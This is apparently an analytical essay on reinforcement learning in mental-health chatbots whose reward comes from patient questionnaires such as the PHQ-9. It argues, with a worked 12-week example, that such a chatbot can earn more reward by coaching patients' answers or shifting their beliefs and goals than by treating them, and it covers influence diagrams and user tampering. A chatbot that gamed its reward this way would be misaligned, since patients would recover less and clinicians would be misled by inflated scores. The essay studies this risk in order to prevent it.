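# Reinforcement Learning in Mental Health Care and the Incentive to Change What Patients Report, Believe and Want

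## Reinforcement learning and symptom questionnaires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and learns from the results to favour those that bring a high numerical score, called the reward. Health researchers have applied it to choosing between antidepressants, timing supportive text messages and setting the intensity of talking therapy for chronic pain. Developers also use it to train the language models behind chatbots. Each of these uses needs a reward that rises when the patient does better. In depression and anxiety, that number usually comes from a self-report, in which the patient fills in a symptom questionnaire or rates their mood or a conversation. A self-report is distinct from the patient's condition, meaning their actual mood, symptoms and daily functioning, although the two usually move together.

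### The learning agent

The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard account of reinforcement learning in a textbook chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. If a chatbot holds weekly sessions with a depressed patient, the agent is the program that decides what the chatbot does next. The environment includes the patient and the patient's job, family and sleep.

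At each time step, here one session, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state: the transcripts so far, the latest questionnaire, the number of missed appointments. On that basis it selects an action. It might help the patient plan an outing, question a belief such as "I always fail", or mostly listen. One step later a reward arrives, together with a new state. (A designer could just as well treat every message as a step, since steps need not match fixed stretches of time.)

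In the formal theory, the state includes everything about the past that affects the future, but no chatbot has all of that information. It has information about a bad night or a quarrel only if the patient mentions it, so it depends on the patient's reports for much of its information about the situation, and often for its reward as well.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. It assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, and the agent learns by changing those probabilities in response to experience. The word "learning" can mislead in a clinic. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, the protocol for a trial in which an agent makes weekly recommendations about each patient's cognitive behavioural therapy, warns newcomers that the term refers to the program's statistical adaptation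 to patient data, not to the coping skills that the patient acquires.

The agent's objective is cumulative reward, which Sutton and Barto write as the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

$R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the current action, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent is "myopic", meaning that only the next reward matters. The horizon is how many steps ahead training counts rewards. A designer can shorten it by lowering $\gamma$ or by cutting off the sum of rewards after a fixed number of steps.

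An invented example shows how much this choice matters. A patient rates each session from 0 to 10, and the chatbot can open the first session in one of two ways. If it reassures the patient, the first three ratings are 8, 5 and 5. If it helps the patient prepare for a dreaded phone call, they are 5, 7 and 8. With a horizon of one session, reassurance scores higher, 8 to 5. If all three sessions count equally, preparing for the call scores higher, 20 to 18. Discounting the three sessions with $\gamma = 0.5$ puts reassurance ahead again, 11.75 to 10.5, and preparation scores higher only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.72. A longer horizon lets training pick up effects that take weeks to appear, whatever those effects are.

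### From answers to a number

Research on depression and chatbots often uses the PHQ-9, the depression module of the Patient Health Questionnaire. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, described its scoring and tested it on 6,000 patients in American clinics. The questionnaire's nine items match the nine symptoms that defined depression in the American diagnostic manual of the time. Two of them read "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" and "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless". The others cover sleep, energy, appetite, self-blame, concentration, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm.

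For each item the patient marks how often the problem has bothered them over the last two weeks. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27. The usual bands are these:

| PHQ-9 total | Severity of depression |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Minimal |
| 5–9 | Mild |
| 10–14 | Moderate |
| 15–19 | Moderately severe |
| 20–27 | Severe |

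Kroenke and colleagues chose multiples of five as the boundaries partly because clinicians can remember them, and partly because other cut points made no noticeable difference to their results. Two other features of the scoring matter when the total is used as a reward. The items measure how often a symptom occurs, not how intense it is, so a patient whose low mood has become much milder but still comes nearly every day still scores 3 on that item. The total also leaves out the question about how difficult the problems have made work, home life and getting along with people.

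The total score works well as a measure of depression at a single point in time. Mental health professionals who had not seen the questionnaires interviewed 580 of the patients by telephone within 48 hours. Among patients they diagnosed with major depression, 88% had scored 10 or more, and 88% of the other patients had scored below 10. Patients with major depression averaged 17.1, and those with no depressive disorder averaged 3.3. When the interviewers asked the same nine questions again, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84. An individual score is less decisive than these averages suggest, because only 7% of the sample had major depression. Even among patients who scored 15 or more, the interviewers diagnosed it in about half.

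The equivalent for anxiety is the GAD-7. Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006) selected its seven items in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, including "Not being able to stop or control worrying". It covers the same two-week period and offers the same four answers. Totals run from 0 to 21, with mild anxiety starting at 5, moderate at 10 and severe at 15.

A mood rating is even shorter, with one question that the patient can answer by sending back a number. Participants in the StayWell trial, described in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, received mood prompts by text message, while the researchers measured the outcome with the GAD-7 and the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its item on suicidal thoughts. A designer can send a single question every day, which would be impractical with a nine-item form covering two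 weeks. However, the answer reflects one moment and may depend as much on the weather as on the treatment.

### From a number to a reward

High scores on these questionnaires mean more symptoms, so the simplest reward is the negative of the final score. *Penalized Q-Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2011) includes an example from depression treatment in which the actions are drugs rather than conversations. The data came from STAR\*D, a large trial in which patients who had not responded well to one treatment moved on to the next level. The state was the rate at which a patient's symptom score had changed during the previous level. The actions were sertraline or bupropion at the second level and nortriptyline or mirtazapine at the third. The reward was the negative of the depression score at the end of the third level, which clinicians supplied using a scale called the QIDS-C16. If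 a designer used the PHQ-9 instead, the only change would be that patients supplied the score.

Clinical trials more often report the change from baseline, or the score before treatment minus the score after it. In the trial of Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot, PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.13 points in four weeks among participants with access to the chatbot and by 2.63 among those on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*. The researchers used this change to evaluate the chatbot, but a developer could also train a chatbot on it.

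The same policy is best for a learning agent under either reward. If a patient starts at 16 and ends at 7, the end-score reward is −7 and the change reward is 9. They differ by the baseline of 16, which the patient reported before the chatbot did anything, so no policy can affect the difference. Rewarding the change after each questionnaire, rather than all at the end, also leaves the best policy the same, as long as later rewards count in full. If the same patient's scores go 16, 13, 10, 7, the three drops add up to 9.

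Rewarding an agent only when a patient crosses a threshold has different effects. Kroenke and colleagues proposed a preliminary definition of clinically significant improvement as a PHQ-9 score below 10 and a fall of at least half. An agent that earns 1 for each patient who meets this definition and 0 for everyone else gets nothing when a patient goes from 24 to 11, but full reward when one goes from 18 to 9. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, a report from a Swedish trial, notes that some researchers have suggested a smaller change, 5 points, as clinically relevant. A patient's PHQ-9 score falls by 5 points if they choose the next lower answer on five of the nine items.

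Timing is a practical difficulty with all of these measures. The PHQ-9 covers two weeks, so if a patient completes it weekly, consecutive questionnaires overlap by a week. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, a study of the mental health chatbot Ash, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaires at the start and at weeks 2, 4, 6 and 10. When questionnaires are two weeks apart, a chatbot with weekly sessions receives one score for every two sessions, and the designer needs data from many patients to estimate which of the chatbot's actions contributed to it. Some patients also stop answering. The study's week-6 figures for worsening symptoms cover 218 of the 305 participants, and a designer who trains on such data must decide what reward to assign to an unanswered questionnaire.

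A rating after each session avoids the delay. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) uses typical questions about how satisfied the person was with the chat overall, whether the therapist "seemed to understand me", and whether it was a "warm" communication partner, though a language model answered them in place of a patient. In *TherapyGym* (2026), the reward is an automated judge's rating of the therapist's skill, with deductions for unsafe replies. But a session rating doesn't measure symptoms, and a patient may enjoy every conversation and remain as depressed as before. In a study by Hull and colleagues, users who reported a better working alliance with Ash at week 2, meaning a stronger bond and more agreement on goals and tasks, tended to have lower PHQ-9 scores at week 6, but the alliance accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Even this figure calls for some caution, because the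 study had no control group and two of its four authors work for the company that makes Ash.

### Why patients' answers are the usual measure

No laboratory test for depression exists, so Kroenke and colleagues checked their questionnaire, the PHQ-9, against interviews in which a professional listened to the patient's account and judged it. The other checks in their study relied even more on what patients reported. For example, patients with higher PHQ-9 scores had, by their own count, more days on which symptoms interfered with their usual activities. In primary care, the lowest scorers counted 2.4 such days in three months and the highest scorers counted 28.1.

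Clinicians can rate symptoms instead, but this takes more time and training. The Hamilton scale, long the standard outcome measure in drug trials for depression, can take a clinician 15 to 30 minutes and requires substantial training, whereas Kroenke and colleagues thought reviewing a completed PHQ-9 was unlikely to take more than a minute. If a chatbot had 1,000 patients, rating them all weekly on the Hamilton scale would take 250 to 500 clinician hours a week. Reinforcement learning adds to this workload because it learns from repeated trials, each of which needs a reward.

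Sensors are cheap and require no effort from the patient. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* reports the DIAMANTE trial, in which an app counted the daily steps of people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. The step count was the main outcome, which suits a programme meant to get people walking. But it is at best an indirect sign that a patient feels like a failure, cannot stop worrying or thinks about being dead. Only the patient can report these experiences, so a measure that excluded such reports would miss much of what depression is.

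Self-reports have biases, and the publishers of symptom questionnaires allow for them. Pfizer's *Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* (1999) says that clinicians should verify every response, because the questionnaire relies on self-report, and that a diagnosis must take into account how well the patient understood the questions. A training process that gives the total score directly to the agent skips these checks.

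Reinforcement learning also uses the questionnaire in a way that the original studies did not examine. Kroenke and colleagues named their study's cross-sectional design as its major limitation, because they had measured patients at only one time and could not say how well the score follows a change. Later work has found the PHQ-9 responsive to treatment, as *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques* notes. But in the validation studies of the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, patients filled in the forms before they saw their physician, and no one involved was learning from the totals how to lower them.

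Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the agent's task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. The weekly chatbot formally meets this condition, since it cannot change how the PHQ-9 is scored or fill in the answers. But it talks every week to the patient who fills them in, and the treatment consists of talking to that patient to change how they feel and think. In the same chapter, they warn against rewarding a stand-in for the real aim, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. The aim of therapy is to improve the patient's condition, but the chatbot is rewarded for a lower PHQ-9 total, whatever made it fall. It may therefore learn to change the patient's answers without improving their condition.

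## Four ways a patient's score can improve

Suppose a patient's PHQ-9 total falls from 16 to 10 over six weeks of sessions with a chatbot. The patient may be less depressed, but the total could fall just as far because they have changed how they fill in the form or how they understand their symptoms, or because they no longer want something they used to miss badly. If the chatbot's reward is the drop from baseline, it is 6 in every case.

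### The definitions

An improvement in condition means that the patient's mood, symptoms or functioning gets better. For example, a patient who used to lie awake almost every night now does so twice a week, so their answer to the sleep item drops from "nearly every day" to "several days".

A report shift is a change in the patient's answers with no matching change in condition, beliefs or preferences. For example, a patient who sleeps as badly as ever, and knows it, might tick "several days" because the chatbot has spent three sessions on a sleep plan and they don't want to seem ungrateful. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal the hoped-for answer. A report shift can also happen without any wish to please, if the patient starts to use "several days" more loosely.

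A belief shift is a change in what the patient believes about themselves, their symptoms or the treatment. If the chatbot convinces a patient that their tiredness comes from a demanding job, they may stop reporting it as a problem, even though they are as tired as before. The new belief may be true or false.

A preference shift is a change in what the patient wants or counts as a good life. For example, a patient who longed for close friends comes to think that friendship is not worth the trouble. They now rate their satisfaction with life at 7 instead of 4, although they spend as much time alone as before.

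Several of these changes can lower a patient's score at the same time, and one can cause another. The patient who gives up on friendship may feel less sad as a result, in which case a changed preference has improved their condition. The definitions do not specify which changes a therapist may properly aim for.

### Response shift

Researchers who measure quality of life have long studied a related problem called response shift, which is a change in a person's internal standards, priorities or understanding of the thing measured. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, trace the term to a 1979 paper by Howard and colleagues about a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the programme than before it, but said in interviews that it had helped them. Howard and colleagues suspected that the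 programme had changed the standard participants used to judge their own dogmatism.

Their remedy was the "then-test", in which participants rate themselves after the programme as they are now and, looking back, as they were at the start. Suppose a patient scores 14 on the PHQ-9 before treatment and 11 after it, but would now give their earlier self an 18. The ordinary comparison shows an improvement of 3 points, and the then-test shows 7. The 4 points between 14 and 18 are the response shift. However, the method relies on memory, and people who expect to have changed tend to recall a past that fits that expectation, so someone who gained nothing from a course may remember having been worse before it.

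In 1999 Sprangers and Schwartz widened the idea to cover three processes. Recalibration is a change in the respondent's internal standard. Vanier and colleagues give the example of a person who rates their back pain at 5 out of 10, then has a far more painful kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. Reprioritisation is a change in how much the parts of a concept matter. For example, after a car crash leaves someone disabled, friendships may come to count for more in their quality of life than physical ability. Reconceptualisation is a change in what the concept includes. A person who considered exhaustion purely physical may, after a period of depression, think of it as part of mental health.

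Vanier and colleagues tightened the definition. On their account, a response shift occurs when the change in the score is not fully explicable by the change in the thing its designers set out to measure. In slightly simplified notation:

$$P(\Delta Y \mid \Delta T) \neq P(\Delta Y \mid \Delta T, Z)$$

Here $\Delta Y$ is the change in the score, $\Delta T$ is the change in the target, such as depression, and $Z$ is anything else, such as how the patient has adapted to being ill. If scores depended only on depression, a researcher who knew $\Delta T$ would learn nothing more about $\Delta Y$ from $Z$. Recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation then become explanations of how a response shift arises.

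These processes match the four-way division only roughly:

| Process | Nearest match in the four-way division |
|---|---|
| Recalibration | Report shift if the patient only uses the scale differently; belief shift if they now see the symptom differently |
| Reprioritisation | Preference shift, if the patient's own values have changed |
| Reconceptualisation | Belief shift about what the illness or the concept includes |

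The person with back pain knows that their back hurts as much as before, so the fall from 5 to 3 is a report shift. Other report shifts fall outside the theory. Vanier and colleagues classify answers distorted by demand characteristics as response bias, because the patient still understands the question the same way. Some preference shifts may fall outside it too. If "quality of life" means having what one wants, then a patient who comes to want less has a higher quality of life, and the higher score is accurate.

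### Tests for response shift in depression treatment

Most studies that bear on depression use factor analysis. The researcher assumes that the underlying severity of depression influences the answers to all the items, estimates how closely each item follows severity, and checks whether these relationships are the same before and after treatment. If patients at the same estimated severity give lower answers to one item after treatment, this counts as recalibration. A change in how closely an item follows severity counts as reprioritisation, and if the item stops following severity altogether, the change counts as reconceptualisation. "Reprioritisation" in this statistical sense does not show that patients want anything different.

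*Response shifts in mental health interventions* (Fokkema, Smits and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to an influential American trial in which patients received psychotherapy or medication. Patients completed the Beck Depression Inventory, a self-report questionnaire, before and after treatment. They appeared to overstate their depression afterward compared with before, and the effect was clearer in the psychotherapy groups. Fokkema and colleagues concluded that patients seemed to have become better at judging their own symptoms. If so, the total scores understated the benefit of treatment, and a chatbot rewarded on those totals would be penalized for teaching patients to notice how they feel.

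The direction of this effect varies between studies. Bulteau, Sauvaget and colleagues (2019), in *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect*, give that trial's sample size as 155 and compare it with two others. Recalibration again made improvement look smaller than it was among 1,025 depressed adults, but made it look larger among 320 adolescents.

*Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* (Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2021) examined response shift in psychological treatment using control groups, which earlier studies had lacked. One of its datasets came from a trial that assigned 255 adults with diabetes and raised depressive symptoms to online cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) or a waiting list. The researchers analysed the 54 treated patients who had completed at least five of the eight lessons and the final questionnaire, along with 92 from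 the waiting list. They found that depressed mood had come to follow overall severity less closely. Correcting for this only slightly changed the effect size of the treated group's fall in depression, from 1.51 to 1.58.

That finding is tentative, because the overall test for response shift was not significant and a specific shift emerged only in a further search. That shift also appeared in patients on the waiting list, which suggests that much of it came with time rather than therapy. If a shift is the same size whatever the chatbot does, it cannot make one of a learning agent's policies score better than another.

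The same paper reports a clearer case of a shift due to treatment, though for insomnia. After online CBT, patients' scores for difficulty staying asleep fell further than their overall insomnia did, and this happened only in the treated group. Correcting for this shift reduced the effect size from 1.92 to 1.75, about 9%. Verdam and colleagues suggest that patients had learned, correctly, that waking at the end of a sleep cycle is normal, which would be a belief shift.

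The largest study found little change over time in what patients' scores meant. In *Measurement Invariant but Non-Normal Treatment Responses in Guided Internet Psychotherapies*, Rosenström, Ritola and colleagues (2021) examined 3,922 patients in a Finnish hospital's online CBT for depression who had completed the Beck inventory at four points. With thousands of patients, a conventional test can fail a questionnaire over trivial changes in meaning, so they instead tested whether they could rule out a change large enough to matter. They could, both for the Beck inventory and for the GAD-7 in 2,218 patients with generalised anxiety disorder.

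*Longitudinal measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire in a German sample* found that PHQ scores at 2, 4, 6 and 12 months were comparable with one another but not fully comparable with baseline scores, which casts doubt on measured changes from baseline.

All these tests detect only items that change differently from the rest. A patient who marks every item one step lower to please the chatbot produces nearly the same pattern as a patient who has improved all round. A questionnaire can therefore pass these tests while its totals contain a good deal of report shift.

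### Reaching goals and dropping them

Preference shift is easiest to see when patients set their own standard. Bulteau and colleagues recommend that depression trials record patients' progress towards personal goals, partly because goals are likely to be linked with response shift. The simplest such measure is the share of goals the patient has reached.

Suppose a patient has six goals and has reached three, for a score of 50%. If treatment helps them reach a fourth, the score rises to 4/6, or 67%. If the chatbot instead persuades them to drop two of the unmet goals, the score rises to 3/4, or 75%, even though they have achieved nothing new.

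In general, a patient who has reached $a$ of $n$ goals scores $(a+1)/n$ after achieving one more and $a/(n-k)$ after dropping $k$ unmet ones. Dropping goals gives the higher score when

$$k > \frac{n}{a+1}$$

If a patient has reached three of six goals, achieving another raises the score from 50% to 67%. Dropping one unreached goal raises it only to 60%, but dropping two raises it to 75%. A patient who has reached only one of the six would have to drop four to gain more than by achieving another. If a patient has reached none, dropping goals leaves the score at zero as long as any goal remains.

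The 75% alone does not establish a preference shift. If one of the dropped goals was to train as a nurse, the patient may still want this and have removed it from the list to end the discussion, which is a report shift. Or they may still want to train but have become convinced that no college would accept them, which is a belief shift. Their preferences have changed only if they no longer want to be a nurse.

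Dropping a goal is not necessarily a loss. Bulteau and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Carver and Scheier that treats scaling back goals as part of normal, healthy self-regulation. The patient may also have wanted to be a nurse only because a parent wanted it. A designer could keep the original six goals in the denominator, so that the score stayed at 50%. That would remove the incentive to talk patients out of their goals, but it would also count a sensible change of mind as no progress.

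### Hard cases

Some questionnaire items measure beliefs. The PHQ-9 covers feeling like a failure, and the Beck inventory has an item on worthlessness. A patient who stops believing that they are worthless has undergone a belief shift, but this also counts as an improvement in condition because the belief is itself a symptom of depression. Acquiring a belief about the symptoms or the treatment, such as "my depression is lifting" or "this chatbot is good for me", does not count as an improvement in condition, however much it lowers the score.

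There is some evidence that these beliefs behave as other symptoms do. *Higher Negative Self-Reference Level in Patients With Personality Disorders and Suicide Attempt(s)* followed 170 patients who received magnetic stimulation of the brain, the antidepressant venlafaxine, or both. Over six weeks, their scores for negative views of themselves fell by about 0.6 points a week, alongside their scores for sad mood and impaired performance. Neither treatment consists of arguing with the patient's opinion of themselves. (Every group had an active treatment, so the study cannot show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.)

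A second difficulty arises when a patient is told that they are improving and then does improve. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient who scored 16 on the PHQ-9 that they are clearly improving, and the patient fills in the form again that evening and scores 13. The chatbot's message could not change how often the patient felt low or slept badly in the two weeks that the form covers, so the 3-point drop is a belief shift or a report shift. Encouraged, the patient starts seeing friends again, and six weeks later they are sleeping and working better and score 8.

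The later fall is an improvement in condition, even though it began with a belief. Vanier and colleagues likewise see no response shift when a psychological process changes the target, as when someone seeks support and becomes less tired, because the score and the target move together. So the same encouraging remark can produce a belief shift by evening and an improvement in condition by week six. Only later evidence about the patient's life can show whether the improvement followed.

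Acceptance-based therapy is harder to classify because it aims to change how patients relate to their symptoms. A patient may have as many anxious thoughts as before but stop fighting them. Since the GAD-7 measures how often a problem has bothered them, they can truthfully give a lower answer. Their condition has improved if they suffer less and do more. Their preferences have probably also shifted, so that being free of anxious thoughts matters less to them. But another patient could give the same lower answer because they have given up on work and company and have little left to be anxious about. To tell these patients apart, a clinician has to ask separately how often the thoughts come, how distressing they are and how the patient spends the day.

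Researchers find the same ambiguity in their data. Verdam and colleagues considered whether patients in the diabetes trial had learned to accept their low mood, but patients on the waiting list changed similarly, which was evidence against therapy being the whole explanation. Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues (2019), in *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology*, found that the meaning of several mood items had changed among 206 Dutch psychiatric outpatients. They left open whether such changes bias the evaluation of a treatment or are part of its purpose.

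### Whether mood is anything beyond sincere report

The four-way division assumes that a patient's condition is distinct from their honest account of it. This is easy to accept for sleep or appetite, but one could object that it fails for mood. Low mood is a feeling that only the patient has, so a patient who sincerely says they feel fine seems unable to be wrong. On this view, when a patient sincerely changes their answer about their mood, their mood has changed, and report shift includes only dishonest or careless answers.

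General doubts about self-knowledge do not answer the objection. *Training novice practitioners to reliably report their meditation experience* (Abdoun, Zorn and colleagues, 2019) describes how a well-known review by Nisbett and Wilson made psychologists distrust introspection. Nisbett and Wilson questioned whether people can identify the causes of their behaviour, but accepted that people may report their inner experience accurately.

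A better reply is that the PHQ-9 requires patients to report how often they have felt low, which depends partly on memory and counting. If a patient rates their mood every evening, records eleven low evenings out of fourteen, and then ticks "several days", the tick is wrong even if none of the evening ratings could be. A patient may also say in March that the past fortnight was fine and in June that the same fortnight was not. Both reports can be sincere, but at least one must be wrong. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a single rating of current mood.

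Low mood also tends to show in other ways that a clinician can look for, such as behaviour, though the best-documented disputes concern fatigue. *FITNET's Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioural Therapy Is Ineffective and May Impede Natural Recovery* (Ghatineh and Vink, 2017), a highly critical review of an online CBT trial for chronic fatigue syndrome, cites three earlier trials in which patients reported improvement after CBT but activity meters showed none. This is good evidence against a patient's claim to be more active, but weaker evidence about how tired they feel, since a person can feel less tired without walking any further.

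Other people's observations are more direct evidence of mood. *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* (Keller, Holtmann and colleagues, 2025) compared self-reports from 224 adolescents in hospital with ratings by clinicians who did not know which treatment each patient had received. The correlation between the two rose from 0.40 at baseline to 0.72 after four weeks. For worthlessness and low self-esteem, it rose from 0.38 to 0.57.

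Patients and clinicians would hardly agree this closely if the self-reports reflected only habits of answering. The rise in agreement over time is harder to interpret. The trial admitted only adolescents with moderate to severe depression, so their scores were bunched together at the start and spread out later, which raises a correlation even if nobody's judgment improves. The clinicians also scored signs such as facial expression, but they based their ratings mainly on interviews, so those ratings are only partly independent of what the patients said.

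Relapse rates are a slower check. If patients who report full recovery relapse as often as those who report lingering symptoms, the reports of recovery have probably missed something. Bulteau and colleagues suggest, without offering data, that symptoms can go undetected when patients' priorities change, and that this could raise the risk of relapse. One patient's relapse proves little, since a bereavement can cause depression in someone who had been entirely well.

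No single check overrides a patient's word about how they feel. But depression lasts for weeks and affects sleep, work and social life as well as answers to questions, so a clinician can have good reason to think that a sincere answer doesn't match the patient's other symptoms. Anyone who believes a sincere mood rating cannot be wrong has to accept that a chatbot improves a patient's mood whenever it gets them to sincerely rate it 8 instead of 5, even if they sleep no better, still miss work and seem just as low to their family.

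## The argument that the reward favours changing the answers

A fall in the patient's PHQ-9 total earns the chatbot the same reward whatever caused it, but this does not yet establish that training would produce a chatbot that changes the answers. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. The patient's answers determine the reward.
2. The chatbot can change those answers by some route other than the patient's condition.
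3. That route sometimes brings more reward than treatment does.
4. Training finds it.

If all four premises hold, training will sometimes favour a chatbot that scores better but helps the patient recover less, even if no developer intends it. Developers choose whether the first premise holds, and it does not hold for a system like the one in the DIAMANTE trial, whose main outcome was a step count. The other three depend on how easily patients' answers move, how well the treatment works and how the learning algorithm explores.

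### Twelve weeks with a chatbot

An invented example shows how the premises combine. A patient's severity starts at 18 on the PHQ-9 scale, and at first they report it accurately. The chatbot's reward is the fall in the reported score after 12 weeks. Each week, the chatbot either treats the patient or coaches their answers.

A week of treatment lowers both actual and reported severity by 1 point. A week of coaching lowers reported severity by 3 points but leaves actual severity unchanged. The chatbot might emphasise the patient's progress just before the questionnaire arrives. Coaching can lower reported severity by at most 6 points in total, because the patient will not deny their symptoms altogether.

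| Weeks of treatment | Weeks of coaching | Final severity | Reported score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 11 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 15 |

Ten weeks of treatment and two weeks of coaching earn the highest reward. The patient ends up 2 points worse than with full treatment but reports a score 4 points better. The harm would be hard to notice because the patient has still improved from 18 to 8 and cannot know that they could have reached 6.

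Coaching earns more reward here because a week of it lowers the reported score by more than a week of treatment does. If a week of coaching lowered the score by only half a point, 12 weeks of treatment would earn the most and the third premise would be false. The reward therefore favours coaching most strongly for the patients whom treatment helps least. If the chatbot cannot help a patient at all, 12 weeks of treatment earn nothing and two weeks of coaching earn 6. Coaching does not deprive this patient of any benefit from treatment, but it lowers their reported score from 18 to 12, or from "moderately severe" to "moderate". A clinician who relies on the score may then see no reason to refer them to someone who could help.

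### Influence diagrams

A designer can look for routes like coaching before any training begins. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this that uses causal influence diagrams. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for what the agent maximises and a circle for any other relevant variable. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means one variable can affect another. An arrow into a square means only that the agent has that information when it acts.

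One example is a program that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect clicks indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the program to find interesting posts, but not to show polarising ones that make the user's clicks more predictable.

In a diagram of the therapy case, the square represents what the chatbot does in its sessions. Arrows run from it to four circles, which represent the patient's condition, beliefs, preferences and way of answering (how they use the scale and how much they want to please). An arrow runs from each circle to the PHQ-9 total, and from the total to the reward. Another arrow runs from beliefs to condition, because a patient who expects to improve may start seeing friends again. Arrows also run into the square from earlier transcripts and scores.

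An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if the variable is a means by which its decision can change the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate the formal condition, which must hold for every optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_a} \mid \mathrm{pa}^A] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^A]$$

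Here $U$ is the total reward and $\mathrm{pa}^A$ is the information the agent has when it acts. $U_{X_a}$ is the reward the agent would get if the variable $X$ took the value it would have had under some other action $a$, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same.

The 12-week example satisfies this condition twice. The best policy, which includes two weeks of coaching, earns a reward of 16. If the patient answered as they would have without coaching, but their severity still fell to 8, the reward would be 10, so the chatbot has an incentive over the way of answering. If their severity were what it would have been without treatment, but the coaching still took 6 points off the report, the reward would be 6, so the chatbot also has an incentive over the patient's severity.

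A simpler, visual test is that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the action through that variable to the reward. All four circles in the therapy diagram pass this test, including the patient's condition, which the developer wanted the chatbot to affect. The test does not separate treatment from manipulation, so a designer has to decide which paths are acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues use the term "delicate state" for a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Their example is a person's political beliefs, but a depressed patient's beliefs about their own worth fit at least as well.

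A path in a diagram also does not prove that the incentive exists. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that causing an event is an instrumental goal for an agent if the agent can cause it and the event raises the agent's reward. If the diagram has no path from the agent's action through the event to the reward, causing the event is not an instrumental goal. But an arrow means only that one variable may affect another, and the effect could be zero. The therapy diagram would look the same even if coaching never changed a patient's answers.

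The diagrams are therefore most useful for ruling out incentives. When the reward is a step count, no path to it runs through how the patient fills in forms, so the agent gains nothing by changing that. Paths through beliefs and preferences remain, since a patient who comes to value exercise walks more. When the reward is based on the PHQ-9, the diagram rules out none of these paths, and only measuring how much each one changes the score can show whether the third premise is true.

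### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used these diagrams to define a risk in programs that recommend news and social media posts. They imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appeared in the cover photos. The program has identical records for both, but only the first student is likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable, $\theta^T$, for the interests that the user's recorded behaviour does not reveal. Since reading can change a person's interests, arrows run from each recommendation to later values of $\theta^T$, and from those values to later clicks.

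User tampering means raising long-run reward by changing the user's preferences, opinions or beliefs. Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions:

- User tampering is *learnable* for an algorithm if and only if the algorithm has an instrumental goal to affect at least one of the variables $\theta^T_t$, the user's hidden interests at time $t$.
- An algorithm *exploits* user tampering if and only if, in at least one state, its learned policy chooses a different action from a hypothetical policy. The hypothetical policy is the one that the same learning process would have produced in a world where actions had no effect on the user's later preferences.

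An algorithm can exploit tampering only if tampering is learnable, but it may never learn to do so, although the algorithm in a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans did. The difference between learnable and exploited tampering corresponds to the fourth premise, that training finds the route. Learnability is weaker than the first three premises combined, because it requires only that influence raises the reward, not that influence ever raises it more than treatment would.

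Neither definition fits therapy well. The coaching in the 12-week example changes only the way the patient answers, not any preference, opinion or belief, so strictly it is not user tampering. Much ordinary therapy, however, does count as user tampering. Suppose a chatbot learns to help patients question the belief that they always fail. If sessions could not change beliefs, nothing would have led the same learning process to favour this technique. The definition covers policies that rely on influencing people, whether or not the influence is good for them, so the chatbot exploits user tampering even if its patients recover.

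It is also hard to apply outside a simulation. A researcher with simulated users can switch off the effect of actions on preferences and train the algorithm again. No one can do this with patients, so a clinic would need some other evidence of what the chatbot would have learned without that effect.

### The patient as the measuring instrument

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "transition tampering", because the user is part of the recommender's environment and the recommender changes how that environment responds. The name comes from the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. They distinguish it from tampering with the reward function, in which an agent alters the rule that converts events into reward, for example by rewriting its own scoring program. A recommender's rule is fixed, since a click earns the same reward whoever makes it.

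The kind of tampering is harder to identify in therapy, because the patient both receives the treatment and supplies the measurements of its effect. It depends on how the developer obtains the reward.

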